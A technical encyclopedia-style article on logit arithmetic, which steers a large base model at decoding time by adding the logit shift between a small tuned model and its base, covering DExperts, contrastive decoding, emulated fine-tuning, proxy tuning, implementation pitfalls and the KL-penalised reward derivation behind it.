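# Logit arithmetic between small tuned models and large base models

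## Base models, tuned models and next-token scores

Logit arithmetic is a family of methods for steering a large language model while it generates text. It takes a model that has had only general training on text and gives it much of the behaviour that further, specialised training would have produced. It does this without changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Instead, it uses two small models, one of which is a further-trained version of the other. At each step, the method calculates how much the further training raised or lowered the small model's score for every possible next word, then adds the same changes to the large model's scores.

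### From scores to text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, give the example of "unicorn", which their models handle as two tokens, "unic" and "orn". Given the text so far, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, an unnormalised score that can be positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over the whole vocabulary, so that for token *i* with logit *s*:

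$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If the vocabulary had three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because the constant cancels in the division. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's probability by *e* (about 2.7) relative to every other token's. The methods in this field rely on the fact that adding logits multiplies probabilities.

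A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so it is 0 for a token that is certain and negative for any other. In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for developers, a model sorts headlines into categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, the token "Art" gets a log-probability of −0.028 (a probability of 97.23%) and "Sports" gets −4.278 (1.39%). The log-probability of a whole text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. At any one step, a token's log-probability equals its logit minus a constant that all tokens share, so the arithmetic gives the same result with either, and papers on the subject use both.

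To produce text, a program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the least likely candidates. Li and colleagues observe that searching for the most probable text tends to give short, repetitive passages, while sampling lets a passage drift off topic. Steering that changes the logits affects greedy decoding only when it changes which token ranks first, but it affects sampling whenever it changes the probabilities.

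### Pretraining and fine-tuning

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large and varied body of text. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge but typically needs careful prompting before it will perform a task (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023, *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*). Fine-tuning is the shorter training that follows, and it makes the model much more usable. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tested base and chat versions of Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, on a set of open-ended instructions called AlpacaFarm. The base model with 70 billion parameters, or weights (70B for short), had a win rate of 3.7%, compared with 90.4% for the chat version of the same size.

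Supervised fine-tuning continues training the model on prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a reward model. It widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, both measured relative to the starting model.

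Llama-2-chat went through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Other tuned models are more specialized. Meta made its 7B CodeLlama-Python model by training Llama-2 7B further on code, and DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by fine-tuning a small mathematics model on worked reasoning from its much larger R1. Logit arithmetic can be used with any of these training methods, since it requires only the small model's versions from before and after tuning.

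A model trained on reward alone can drift towards odd text that happens to score well, so the RLHF objective normally subtracts a penalty for distance from the base model. The usual measure of distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. To compute it between two models, one generates texts with the first model, takes the logarithm of the ratio between the first model's probability and the second's for each text, and averages the results. The average is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the first model produces more texts to which the second assigns a low probability. Swapping the two models generally gives a different number.

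### The problem and the idea

Direct fine-tuning changes the large model's weights, and the compute required rises with the number of weights. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a group that can fine-tune the 7B version of Falcon but may be unable to fine-tune the 180B one. Training for long reasoning takes a lot of compute even for small models. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, cite thousands of GPU hours for reinforcement learning on a 1.5B model. When a developer keeps the weights private, outsiders cannot fine-tune the model unless the developer offers tuning as a service. Small models, by contrast, are often public in both base and tuned versions.

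The idea is to take the change that fine-tuning made to a small model's logits and add it to the logits of a large model at every step of generation:

$$s_{\text{steered}} = s_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{base}})$$

Here $s_{\text{large}}$ is the logits of the large target model, the frozen model being steered, which is usually a base model. The logits of the small tuned model are $s_{\text{tuned}}$, and those of the small base model, the same small model before fine-tuning, are $s_{\text{base}}$. The difference in brackets is the logit shift, and the strength α, which is 1 by default, sets how much of it to add. Softmax then turns the steered logits into probabilities. In its plain form, the sum requires all three models to share a vocabulary because it adds and subtracts scores token by token. Some papers call the small tuned model the expert and the small base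 model the anti-expert, while work on reasoning calls the tuned model the guider.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate what each model contributes with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Their small tuned model gives higher probability to places, as the question requires, but gets the city wrong. The small base model spreads its probability over his year of birth and two cities. Dividing the tuned model's probabilities by the base model's isolates a preference for answering with a place. The large base model assigns more probability to the right facts but does not reliably answer the question. Reweighting its probabilities by that preference makes the correct city the most probable answer.

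### From DExperts to long reasoning

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) introduced the formula, including α, to control the tone of generated text, and showed that small models could steer a larger one this way. Dou and colleagues had briefly explored combining logits from several models for machine translation in 2019. To make GPT-2 less toxic, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one small model on inoffensive online comments and another on toxic ones, then added the logits of the first and subtracted those of the second. In most later work, the subtracted model is the small model before tuning, so the difference between the two small models represents a whole course of training rather than the single trait isolated in *DExperts*.

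Contrastive decoding, introduced in October 2022, compared models of different sizes and used no fine-tuned model. Li and colleagues scored each candidate token by its log-probability under a large model minus its log-probability under a small one, reasoning that small models are more prone to repetition and incoherence. This subtraction can give a high score to a token that is very unlikely under both models. In one of their examples, the large model gives the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of about three in a billion, but the small model's probability is tens of thousands of times lower, so the token gets the highest score. To prevent this, they considered only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's top choice.

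Mitchell and colleagues published emulated fine-tuning (EFT) in October 2023. They derived the three-model sum from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which gave it a theoretical basis and removed the need for a tunable strength. Their purpose was largely scientific. They combined pretraining at one model size with fine-tuning at another to see which abilities depend on the scale of each stage.

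Proxy tuning followed in January 2024. Liu and colleagues describe EFT as contemporary work with the same equation. They added a test of the method as a practical substitute for direct fine-tuning, on existing benchmarks and on code, trivia and mathematics as well as chat. They also pointed out that the terms can be regrouped as $s_{\text{tuned}} + (s_{\text{large}} - s_{\text{base}})$, which starts from the small tuned model and adds what a larger pretraining run contributes. The bracketed term is the difference used in contrastive decoding.

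*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, May 2024) samples pieces of text from the large model and uses the small pair only to rank them, leaving the large model's scores unchanged.

In July 2025, Zhang and colleagues released the first version of ThinkLogit, which extended logit arithmetic to long reasoning. They argue that earlier applications mostly dealt with local features such as vocabulary and style, while in long reasoning a model must sustain behaviors like backtracking and checking over thousands of tokens. They steered the target model, Qwen2.5-32B, with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is 21 times smaller. In the October 2025 version, they report an average gain of 21.5% over the unsteered model on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. This closes only about 30% of the gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model the same size as the target that DeepSeek fine-tuned directly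 on 800,000 examples.

### Four levels of access to the large model

Which of these methods a person can use depends on what the large model's owner exposes. If the weights are available, as they are for Llama-2 70B, any method is possible, including direct fine-tuning, and the reasons to use logit arithmetic are cost and convenience.

Access to all the logits at each step is enough to run proxy tuning and EFT in full. A company could in principle give this access while keeping its weights private, so Liu and colleagues urge developers to share their models' output probabilities.

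Commercial interfaces that report scores have usually given only a few top log-probabilities. OpenAI's 2023 recipe had a limit of five tokens per position. A later page of OpenAI's Java documentation, *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, gives a limit of 20, and LangChain, a software library that connects to many vendors' models, lists a range of 1 to 20 for Google's. At this level of access, one can reweight only the visible tokens, so the possible effect depends on how many there are. With the top 100 log-probabilities of GPT-3 Ada, Liu and colleagues cut the average toxicity score of the worst continuation per prompt from 0.525 to 0.293, about as low as they had reached with GPT-2. For GPT-3.5, the proxy tuning experiments had only the top five, and the interface could not continue a partly written answer, which limited the experiments to one-token answers. Liu and colleagues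 therefore used multiple-choice questions about recent news, where only the letters A to D mattered, and accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%.

If the interface returns only text, the logits cannot be added, but weak-to-strong search still works because the small pair can score text from any model. The full method requires the large model to continue from a given partial answer, since the search extends the best pieces step by step. Some current interfaces no longer allow this. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software vendor's changelog, reports that Claude models from version 4.6 on do not accept a prefilled start to their answer, and a user's forum post, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, reproduces an error message saying the same. Controls over sampling are disappearing as well. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release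 notes* (2026), version 1.0 of the company's Python library dropped the old text-completion interface and the temperature setting, which governs how random the sampling is. With an interface like this, one can still use only the simplest case that Zhou and colleagues describe, which is to sample several complete answers and keep the one whose probability under the small tuned model is highest relative to its probability under the small base model.

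## Combining three models at one decoding step

If all of the large target model's logits are available, a short program is enough to steer it. Northeastern University's *Proxy Tuning*, a course notebook, contains one of a few dozen lines. The large target model is Llama 3.1 8B and the small base model is Llama 3.2 1B. The small tuned model is a copy of the 1B model after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems. The procedure has seven steps:

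1. Choose a small base model and a tuned version of it, both with the same vocabulary as the large target model.
2. Write the prompt in the format that suits each model.
3. Run each model on its prompt plus the answer so far, to get one logit per token in the vocabulary.
4. Subtract the small base model's logits from the small tuned model's, and add the difference to the large target model's logits.
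5. Apply softmax.
6. Pick a token, either the most probable one or a random draw.
7. Append that token to all three contexts and return to step 3, until the program picks an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

The small tuned model scores possible next tokens for the text that the combined models have produced so far, rather than generating a separate answer. That text may contain words to which the small model would have given a low probability.

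The program has to add the shift at every step. In the proxy tuning experiments with chat models, Liu and colleagues found that the shift changed the large base model's top token at fewer than a quarter of positions, most often near the start of the answer. But steering only the first few tokens had limited effect because the base model tended to fall back into endless repetition.

The notebook's test is too small to show whether steering improves accuracy. The steered model solved 7 of 50 problems, while the 8B base model and the tuned 1B model solved 6 each. The test does show a change in format, since three of the 8B base model's replies contained no number and every reply from the steered model contained at least one.

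### Logits, log-probabilities and products

The program can add either logits or log-probabilities, because at any one step a model's two sets of scores differ only by a constant *c*:

$$\log p(i) = s(i) - c, \qquad c = \log \sum_j e^{s(j)}$$

Writing each model's logits as log-probabilities plus its own constant gives

$$s_{\text{large}} + s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{base}} = \log p_{\text{large}} + \log p_{\text{tuned}} - \log p_{\text{base}} + (c_{\text{large}} + c_{\text{tuned}} - c_{\text{base}})$$

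The bracket adds the same amount to every token, so it cancels in the final softmax. Raising *e* to the power of both sides turns the sum into a product and a quotient:

$$p_{\text{steered}}(i) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_{\text{large}}(i)\; \frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(i)}{p_{\text{base}}(i)}$$

where *Z* is the total over the vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In *DExperts*, Liu and colleagues describe the ratio as a scaling coefficient for each token. A strength α other than 1 becomes an exponent on that ratio.

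Rounding can slightly change the result. The notebook's models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. A logit difference of that size changes the odds between two tokens by about 13%. Converting the logits to 32-bit numbers before adding them avoids further rounding.

The following example uses invented numbers and a vocabulary of only three tokens. It adapts the EFT paper's question about where Yo-Yo Ma was born. He was born in Paris in 1955, so "1955" is his correct birth year but does not answer the question.

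| | 1955 | Paris | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Small base model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Small tuned model | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Small tuned ÷ small base | 0.07 | 2.20 | 2.60 |
| Large base × that ratio | 0.037 | 0.770 | 0.260 |
| Steered model (previous row ÷ 1.067) | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.24 |

On its own, the small tuned model would answer "Beijing" and the large base model "1955", but the combination answers "Paris". Fine-tuning cut the small model's probability for "1955" to a fifteenth of its former value, and applying the same cut to the large model puts the year below Paris. Fine-tuning also multiplied the small model's probability for Beijing by 2.6 and for Paris by 2.2, a slight shift towards the wrong city. The large base model favours Paris over Beijing by 3.5 to 1, and this shift reduces the ratio to about 3 to 1.

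The method would have failed in this example if fine-tuning had raised Beijing's probability more than 3.5 times as much as Paris's. The steered model would then have answered "Beijing" despite the large model's better knowledge. Errors that the small model picks up during fine-tuning carry over to the steered model's answer, while those it already had cancel in the ratio.

### Two readings of the formula

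A fine-tuned model's logits equal its base model's logits plus the change that fine-tuning made. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) uses this identity to explain proxy tuning. For a large model that nobody has fine-tuned, the change is unknown, so proxy tuning takes the change between a small base model and its fine-tuned version and adds that to the large model's logits instead.

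The regrouped sum starts with the small tuned model and adds the effect of size, $s_{\text{large}} - s_{\text{base}}$. In the example, dividing the large base model's probabilities by the small base model's gives 0.92 for "1955", 1.75 for Paris and 0.50 for Beijing. Multiplying the small tuned model's probabilities by these ratios gives 0.037, 0.770 and 0.260, as before. The small tuned model already answers with a city, and the larger pretraining run corrects that city from Beijing to Paris.

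Both readings rest on a single assumption. Suppose that fine-tuning would change the large model's logits exactly as it changed the small model's:

$$s_{\text{large tuned}} - s_{\text{large}} = s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{base}}$$

Rearranging the terms gives

$$s_{\text{large tuned}} - s_{\text{tuned}} = s_{\text{large}} - s_{\text{base}}$$

which means that size makes the same difference after fine-tuning as before it. The formula has no term for anything that a model learns in fine-tuning only because it is large.

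Disappointing results are easier to understand if the combination is treated as the small tuned model plus the difference between a large and a small base model. When Liu and colleagues steered the 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2 with the 7B CodeLlama-Python model, the combination did worse than the small tuned model alone in three of four comparisons on coding problems. Adding the difference between two general-purpose base models, which is meant to capture the benefit of size, evidently did not help a model that already specialised in code. The researchers hypothesise that generic pretraining at a larger scale does not help once a model has been trained for a particular domain. It therefore makes sense to test the small tuned model alone first, because there is no reason to run the large model if the small one does as well as the combination.

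### Choosing the small pair

The subtraction should leave only what fine-tuning changed, so the small base model should be the exact model from which fine-tuning started. Everything the two small models share, including gaps in their knowledge and habits of phrasing, then cancels. Liu and colleagues subtracted the logits of Llama-2 7B from those of CodeLlama-Python 7B, which was trained from it. If they had used a different 7B base model, the shift would also contain every difference between the two pretraining runs.

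*DExperts* includes a toxicity experiment with a poorly matched pair. Liu and colleagues kept the model tuned on toxic comments but replaced its inoffensive counterpart with GPT-2 itself. The average toxicity score of the worst continuation per prompt still fell, from 0.527 without steering to 0.352, not far from the 0.314 of the matched pair. But perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a larger model, rose to 52.0, against 32.4 with the matched pair, and the continuations became less varied. Liu and colleagues think the weaker contrast is the likely cause. GPT-2 and a model of toxic comments differ in toxicity and in everything else that distinguishes online comments from ordinary web text. A mismatched pair can therefore be hard to notice if one checks only the intended trait, because that trait does change, while the damage appears in awkward or repetitive wording.

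The large model can come from a different family than the small pair. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* used a 1B pair from the OLMo 2 family to steer Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination consistently outperformed both the large base model and the small tuned model. The two families have different vocabularies, so the models had to be combined byte by byte.

For a narrow trait, a small pair with little training can be enough. In *DExperts*, the smallest GPT-2 pair reduced toxicity slightly more than the largest, but with higher perplexity (38.2 against 32.4). Training on about 650 toxic comments, which took about three minutes on one GPU, was enough to match the strongest competing method, and larger training sets gave better results. These results do not show that a small, briefly trained pair would be enough for general chat behaviour, for which the proxy tuning experiments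 used Meta's heavily trained 7B chat model.

When the three models share a vocabulary, each position in their lists of logits stands for the same piece of text. Northeastern University picked Llama 3.2 1B because it has the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, as Llama 3.1 8B. CodeLlama also kept Llama-2's tokenizer. The tokenizer is often public even when the model is closed, as Liu and colleagues note of GPT-4, so an outsider can at least check whether a pair of small open models would be compatible. If two vocabularies differ in length, plain addition usually stops the program with an error. If they have the same length but a different order, the program runs but produces gibberish, because the shift computed for one token is added to another token's logit.

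### A prompt for each model

Chat models train on conversations in which special tokens mark the start and end of each speaker's turn. A chat template inserts these markers around a user's message. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes an option that also adds the marker for the start of the assistant's reply. Without that marker, a chat model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. General pretraining does not teach a base model to treat these markers as turn boundaries.

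In their tests of instruction following, Liu and colleagues put the question inside Llama-2's instruction markers for the small chat model and gave the small and large base models plain text. They left cues such as "Answer:" outside the markers so that all three models continued from the same words. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often invite a common misconception, they also gave the chat model alone a system message with instructions to be helpful, safe and honest, and not to give false information when it did not know the answer.

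When the models receive different prompts, the logit shift includes the effect of the markers as well as the effect of training. On TruthfulQA, it also includes the effect of the system message, which, according to Liu and colleagues, greatly improves the chat models' performance. An instruction in the small tuned model's prompt can therefore influence the large model through the shift, which is useful for getting better answers but confounds measurements of what fine-tuning itself changed.

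Giving all three models the same chat template would remove that factor, but the base models were not trained to interpret the template's markers, and any odd predictions that resulted would enter the sum. Plain text avoids this problem but may deprive a chat model of the format in which it learned to respond. Work from Northeastern University uses plain text throughout, with the problem followed by "Answer:", which is reasonable for a small model tuned on one task instead of general conversation.

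Adding worked examples to the prompt is a common way to get usable answers from a base model, but it works poorly with a chat model. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-2-chat had trouble following the format of such examples and usually tried to answer every question in the prompt. They therefore used no examples with any of the models.

Papers do not always report these details. Mitchell and colleagues, for instance, do not state which template each model received in the EFT experiments, so anyone repeating a published result should check the code. Typical signs of a wrong format are a reply that extends the question, goes on to invent the user's next message, or contains stray markers as ordinary text.

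### Knowing when to stop

Base models often fail to end an answer. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama-2 13B for famous actors who had started on Broadway, it repeated the question as the title of a Yahoo Answers page until it reached the length limit. The steered version introduced the topic, listed actors with a few details on each, and finished with a closing sentence. End-of-text is a token in the vocabulary, so the shift can raise its probability where the small tuned model would stop. For most of the instruction-following tests, Liu and colleagues needed no stopping rule except a maximum length.

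The program has to check for the token that the small tuned model uses to end its answer. In the Northeastern notebook, all three models share one end-of-text token, and the loop stops when that token has the highest combined logit. Some chat models, however, end a turn with a different token from the one their base models use to end a document. A program that checks only for the document token will continue past the end of a good reply and generate unrelated text or an imaginary new exchange.

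Some tasks need further rules. For completing a single Python function, Liu and colleagues stopped generation at any text that began a new function or class. They also set the logits of "pass" and "..." to minus infinity, because either can be a valid placeholder in an unfinished exercise. It is safest to apply such a ban after adding the small models' logit difference to the large model's logits. If a token's logit is already minus infinity in both small models, subtracting one from the other gives an undefined value, which makes the softmax undefined for the entire vocabulary.

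### When tiny probabilities lift a bad token

A ratio can be very large even when both of its terms are tiny, and sometimes this is what a user wants. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model on worked solutions to word problems, in which the final answer always follows four hash signs. A base model would be very unlikely to write an answer that way, but more than 99.7% of the steered large models' answers did. The format appeared even when the mathematics was wrong. For a problem about selling duck eggs, the steered 13B model used the required notation throughout, but wrote that 13 − 28 = 15 and put 30 after the hash signs instead of 18.

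The formula gives a large ratio the same weight even when it arises by accident. Language models estimate the probabilities of very rare tokens poorly, and a small absolute error in one of these probabilities can change a ratio a thousandfold. In the EFT paper, Mitchell and colleagues look for this problem in the ratio that represents the benefit of size, which is the large base model's probability divided by the small base model's. If the small base model gives a poor token far too low a probability, the division can rank that token first.

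In the "NetMessage" case that Li and colleagues report, the ratio was about 37,500. Contrastive decoding ranks tokens by that ratio alone, whereas the three-model sum multiplies it by the small tuned model's probability. If the tuned model gave the token the same probability as the small model in their case, 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, the product would be only 3 × 10⁻⁹, too low for the token to rank near the top. If the tuned model gave it a probability of one in 100,000, the product would be 0.375, and the token could rank first.

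The small tuned model thus provides a safeguard that contrastive decoding lacks, which probably explains why EFT and proxy tuning produce fluent text without a filter, while contrastive decoding needs one. When Li and colleagues removed the filter that excludes improbable tokens from contrastive decoding, perplexity rose from 18 to about 200,000, and MAUVE, a score for how closely generated text resembles human writing, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

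The failure would typically appear as a single out-of-place token, such as a fragment of code or half of an unrelated word, in otherwise fluent text. That token goes into all three models' contexts, so the rest of the answer has to continue from it. Sampling makes this failure more likely than greedy decoding does, because it can draw a bad token that isn't ranked first.

One remedy is to restrict the candidates before adding the shift. In *DExperts*, Liu and colleagues kept only the large base model's top-p set, the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen value *p*. They gave every other token a logit of minus infinity, so no ratio can bring it back. This rule also blocks useful tokens to which the large base model assigns low probability, which could include the four hash signs.

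Mitchell and colleagues tried a milder filter. For tokens outside the small tuned model's top-p set, they fixed the up-scaling weight (the large base model's probability divided by the small base model's) at 1. Those tokens remain available but keep the low score that the small tuned model gave them.

The two remedies give different results in the three-token example. With *p* at 0.8, the large base model's set contains "1955" and Paris, so the *DExperts* rule removes Beijing, and the probability of Paris rises to 0.95. The small tuned model's set contains Beijing and Paris, so the EFT filter affects only "1955", whose score changes from 0.037 to 0.040. The probabilities become 0.04 for "1955", 0.72 for Paris and 0.24 for Beijing, almost the same as without a filter.

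Mitchell and colleagues tested their filter on up-scaled Llama-2 models, with GPT-4 counting factual errors and rating helpfulness:

| Value of *p* | Factual errors per prompt | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.348 | 67.0 |

The paper describes the result as a mild improvement in both factuality and helpfulness. Factuality improved only at 0.95, where the filter prevented about one error in every 90 prompts. At 0.9, it added an error in roughly every 19 prompts, a change several times as large. The helpfulness scores barely changed. If runaway ratios had been causing many of the errors, limiting them should have helped more clearly. The plain sum is therefore a reasonable default, and a filter at 0.95 is worth trying if stray tokens appear in the output.

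## Why a log-probability ratio can stand in for a reward

In Mitchell and colleagues' derivation of EFT, the log-probability ratio between the small tuned model and the small base model serves as a reward. The algebra is short, and it shows what is mathematically guaranteed and what depends on small and large models being alike.

### The best model under a KL penalty

Let *x* be a prompt, *y* a complete answer and *r*(*x*, *y*) a reward, a number that is higher for better answers. RLHF looks for the model *p* with the highest expected reward minus the KL penalty, measured from a reference model that is usually the model before this training:

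$$\max_p \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference. Without the penalty, the best model would put all its probability on the answer with the highest reward.

The KL divergence is also an average over the model's own answers, so both terms fit under one average:

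$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p(y|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \right]$$

Now consider a model that multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

$$p^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *Z*(*x*) is the total over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

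$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the average cancels the reference model and leaves

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term does not depend on *p*. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two models are identical, so *p*\* is the one best solution.

Suppose the reference model gives a probability of 0.8 to a poor answer with reward 0, and 0.2 to a good answer with reward 1. If β is 0.5, the exponential factors are 1 and about 7.4, and the best model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. If β is 5, the penalty for departing from the reference model is weighted ten times as heavily, and the probabilities move only to 0.77 and 0.23.

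The rewards can also be recovered from the log-ratios. With β at 0.5, multiplying the log-ratios by β gives −0.41 and 0.59, and adding the constant β log *Z*(*x*), which is 0.41, gives back the rewards of 0 and 1. This constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when two answers to that prompt are compared, and DPO relies on this cancellation. Comparing the scaled log-ratios across prompts can mislead, because each prompt has its own constant.

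### A reward for every tuned model

We can also start with any tuned model and its base model, and define the reward as β times the log of the ratio of their probabilities (tuned over base). When we substitute this reward into the formula for *p*\*, the exponential becomes the ratio, the base model cancels, and *Z*(*x*) equals 1, which leaves the tuned model. Every tuned model is therefore optimal for some reward, relative to its own base.

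Mitchell and colleagues stress that a tuned model has an implicit reward however it was tuned. Vicuna, which learned by supervised fine-tuning on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, has one just as Llama-2-chat does. The value of β doesn't matter here, since the reward scales with it, and EFT sets it to 1.

Because the result is an identity, a high implicit reward does not guarantee that an answer is good. Fine-tuning a model to insult people would produce an implicit reward that is high for insults. The identity also does not recover the reward that a developer used, because RLHF in practice stops short of the optimum and the implicit reward describes the model that training produced, including its failures. Meta's reward models for Llama-2-chat, for example, could well rank a pair of answers differently from the ratio between the chat model and its base.

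### Putting in a larger reference model

EFT keeps the small pair's reward and replaces the reference model with the large base model. The optimum becomes

$$p_{\text{EFT}}(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_{\text{large}}(y|x)\; \frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(y|x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y|x)}$$

which is the product from the previous section, applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. Zhou and colleagues describe the same step as using two reference models, one that defines the reward and another that limits how far the text may stray. *Z*(*x*) is no longer 1, because the small base model in the denominator does not cancel the large one. A strength α other than 1 scales the reward before this step.

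The formula is exact given the small pair's reward, but using it means assuming that direct fine-tuning would have optimised the large model for the same reward.

The assumption holds perfectly in one case, where a developer trains both models with the same explicit reward and the same β, and both reach the optimum. Each model's log-ratio, multiplied by β, then equals that reward minus a constant for the prompt. The constants cancel in the normalisation, so applying the small pair's ratio to whole answers from the large base model gives exactly the same result as fine-tuning the large model directly.

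Supervised fine-tuning fits the assumption less well. If a small and a large model both learned to imitate the same answers perfectly, they would end with identical probabilities. But because they started from different base models, their ratios would differ, and the small pair's ratio would be wrong for the large model. Actual training never reaches perfect imitation, and chat models usually go through both kinds of training, so the algebra alone doesn't determine how large the error is.

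### Normalising one token at a time

*Z*(*x*) is also difficult to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ different texts of 100 tokens. Mitchell and colleagues call the sum intractable and normalise at each token instead, as every practical version of the arithmetic does. The division by 1.067 in the Yo-Yo Ma example was one such normalisation.

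At step *t*, the normaliser is

$$Z_t = \sum_i p_{\text{large}}(i)\; \frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(i)}{p_{\text{base}}(i)}$$

where all three probabilities depend on the text so far. Sampling token by token therefore divides the weight of a complete answer by the product of all the normalisers along its path. The whole-text rule divides every answer's weight by the same *Z*(*x*). The two agree only if that product comes out the same for every answer.

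The agreement holds when the large and small base models are the same model and α is 1. The base model then cancels at every step, so the normaliser is the sum of the tuned model's probabilities, which is 1. The agreement generally fails if either condition changes. With a single base model but α at 2, for example, the normaliser is the sum over tokens of the tuned model's squared probability divided by the base model's probability. This exceeds 1 wherever the two models differ, and it varies with context.

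An invented example with two-token answers shows what can go wrong when the small and large base models differ. The first token is A or B. The large base model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the small pair's ratio is 1 for both, so the shift leaves them equally likely. Fine-tuning favoured one of the two possible second tokens, with a ratio of 1.5, and disfavoured the other, with a ratio of 0.5. The large base model gives the favoured token a probability of 0.9 after A but only 0.1 after B.

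The normaliser at the second step is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.4 after A, and 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.6 after B. The four possible answers then have these probabilities:

| Answer | Large base model | Ratio | Whole-text rule | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then favoured token | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.675 | 0.482 |
| A, then disfavoured token | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| B, then favoured token | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
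| B, then disfavoured token | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.375 |
| All answers starting with A | 0.50 | | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Under the whole-text rule, 70% of answers begin with A, because A usually leads to a favoured token. Token-by-token sampling chooses the first token before the second token's ratios can affect the choice, so A stays at 50%. The unsteered model ends 50% of its answers in a favoured token. The whole-text rule raises this to 75%, while token-by-token sampling raises it to 61%, less than half of the available improvement.

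The correction is easy in this example. Multiplying each first token's probability by the normaliser that follows it gives 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.70 for A and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for B. A longer answer would require the normalisers of all later steps along every possible continuation, which brings back the intractable sum. The error from omitting the correction is small if the normalisers barely vary between continuations. It is likely to be larger when an early choice, such as the method for solving a problem, determines whether the large model goes on to write text that the small pair scores highly.

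### What the score of a partial answer means

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole answer as a single choice. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) redoes the derivation with each token as a separate choice, which also gives a meaning to the log-ratio of an unfinished answer.

They use the idea of value from reinforcement learning. The value *V* of a partial answer is the best total that a model could expect from that point on, counting future reward minus the future KL penalty. If *s* is the text so far, *a* is the next token and *s′* is the text with that token added, then for the optimal model

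$$\beta \log \frac{p^*(a|s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

The log-ratio for one token equals any reward received at that token plus the change in the answer's value, a measure of the reward still to come. When people judge only finished answers, the reward arrives at the last token, so every earlier log-ratio is just the change in value.

When the log-ratios are summed over a partial answer, the intermediate values cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the value of the partial answer minus the value of the bare prompt. The sum therefore estimates how much the answer's prospects have improved since the model began to write. Weak-to-strong search uses this sum to rank unfinished text. At the end of the answer, the actual reward replaces the final value, and the value of the bare prompt is the constant β log *Z*(*x*) from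 the first derivation.

A single token's log-ratio is harder to interpret. Rafailov and colleagues draw on an older theorem that many ways of distributing reward over the tokens lead to the same optimal model. A high log-ratio may mean that a token is good in itself, or only that it makes a good ending more likely, and the two models' probabilities don't show which.

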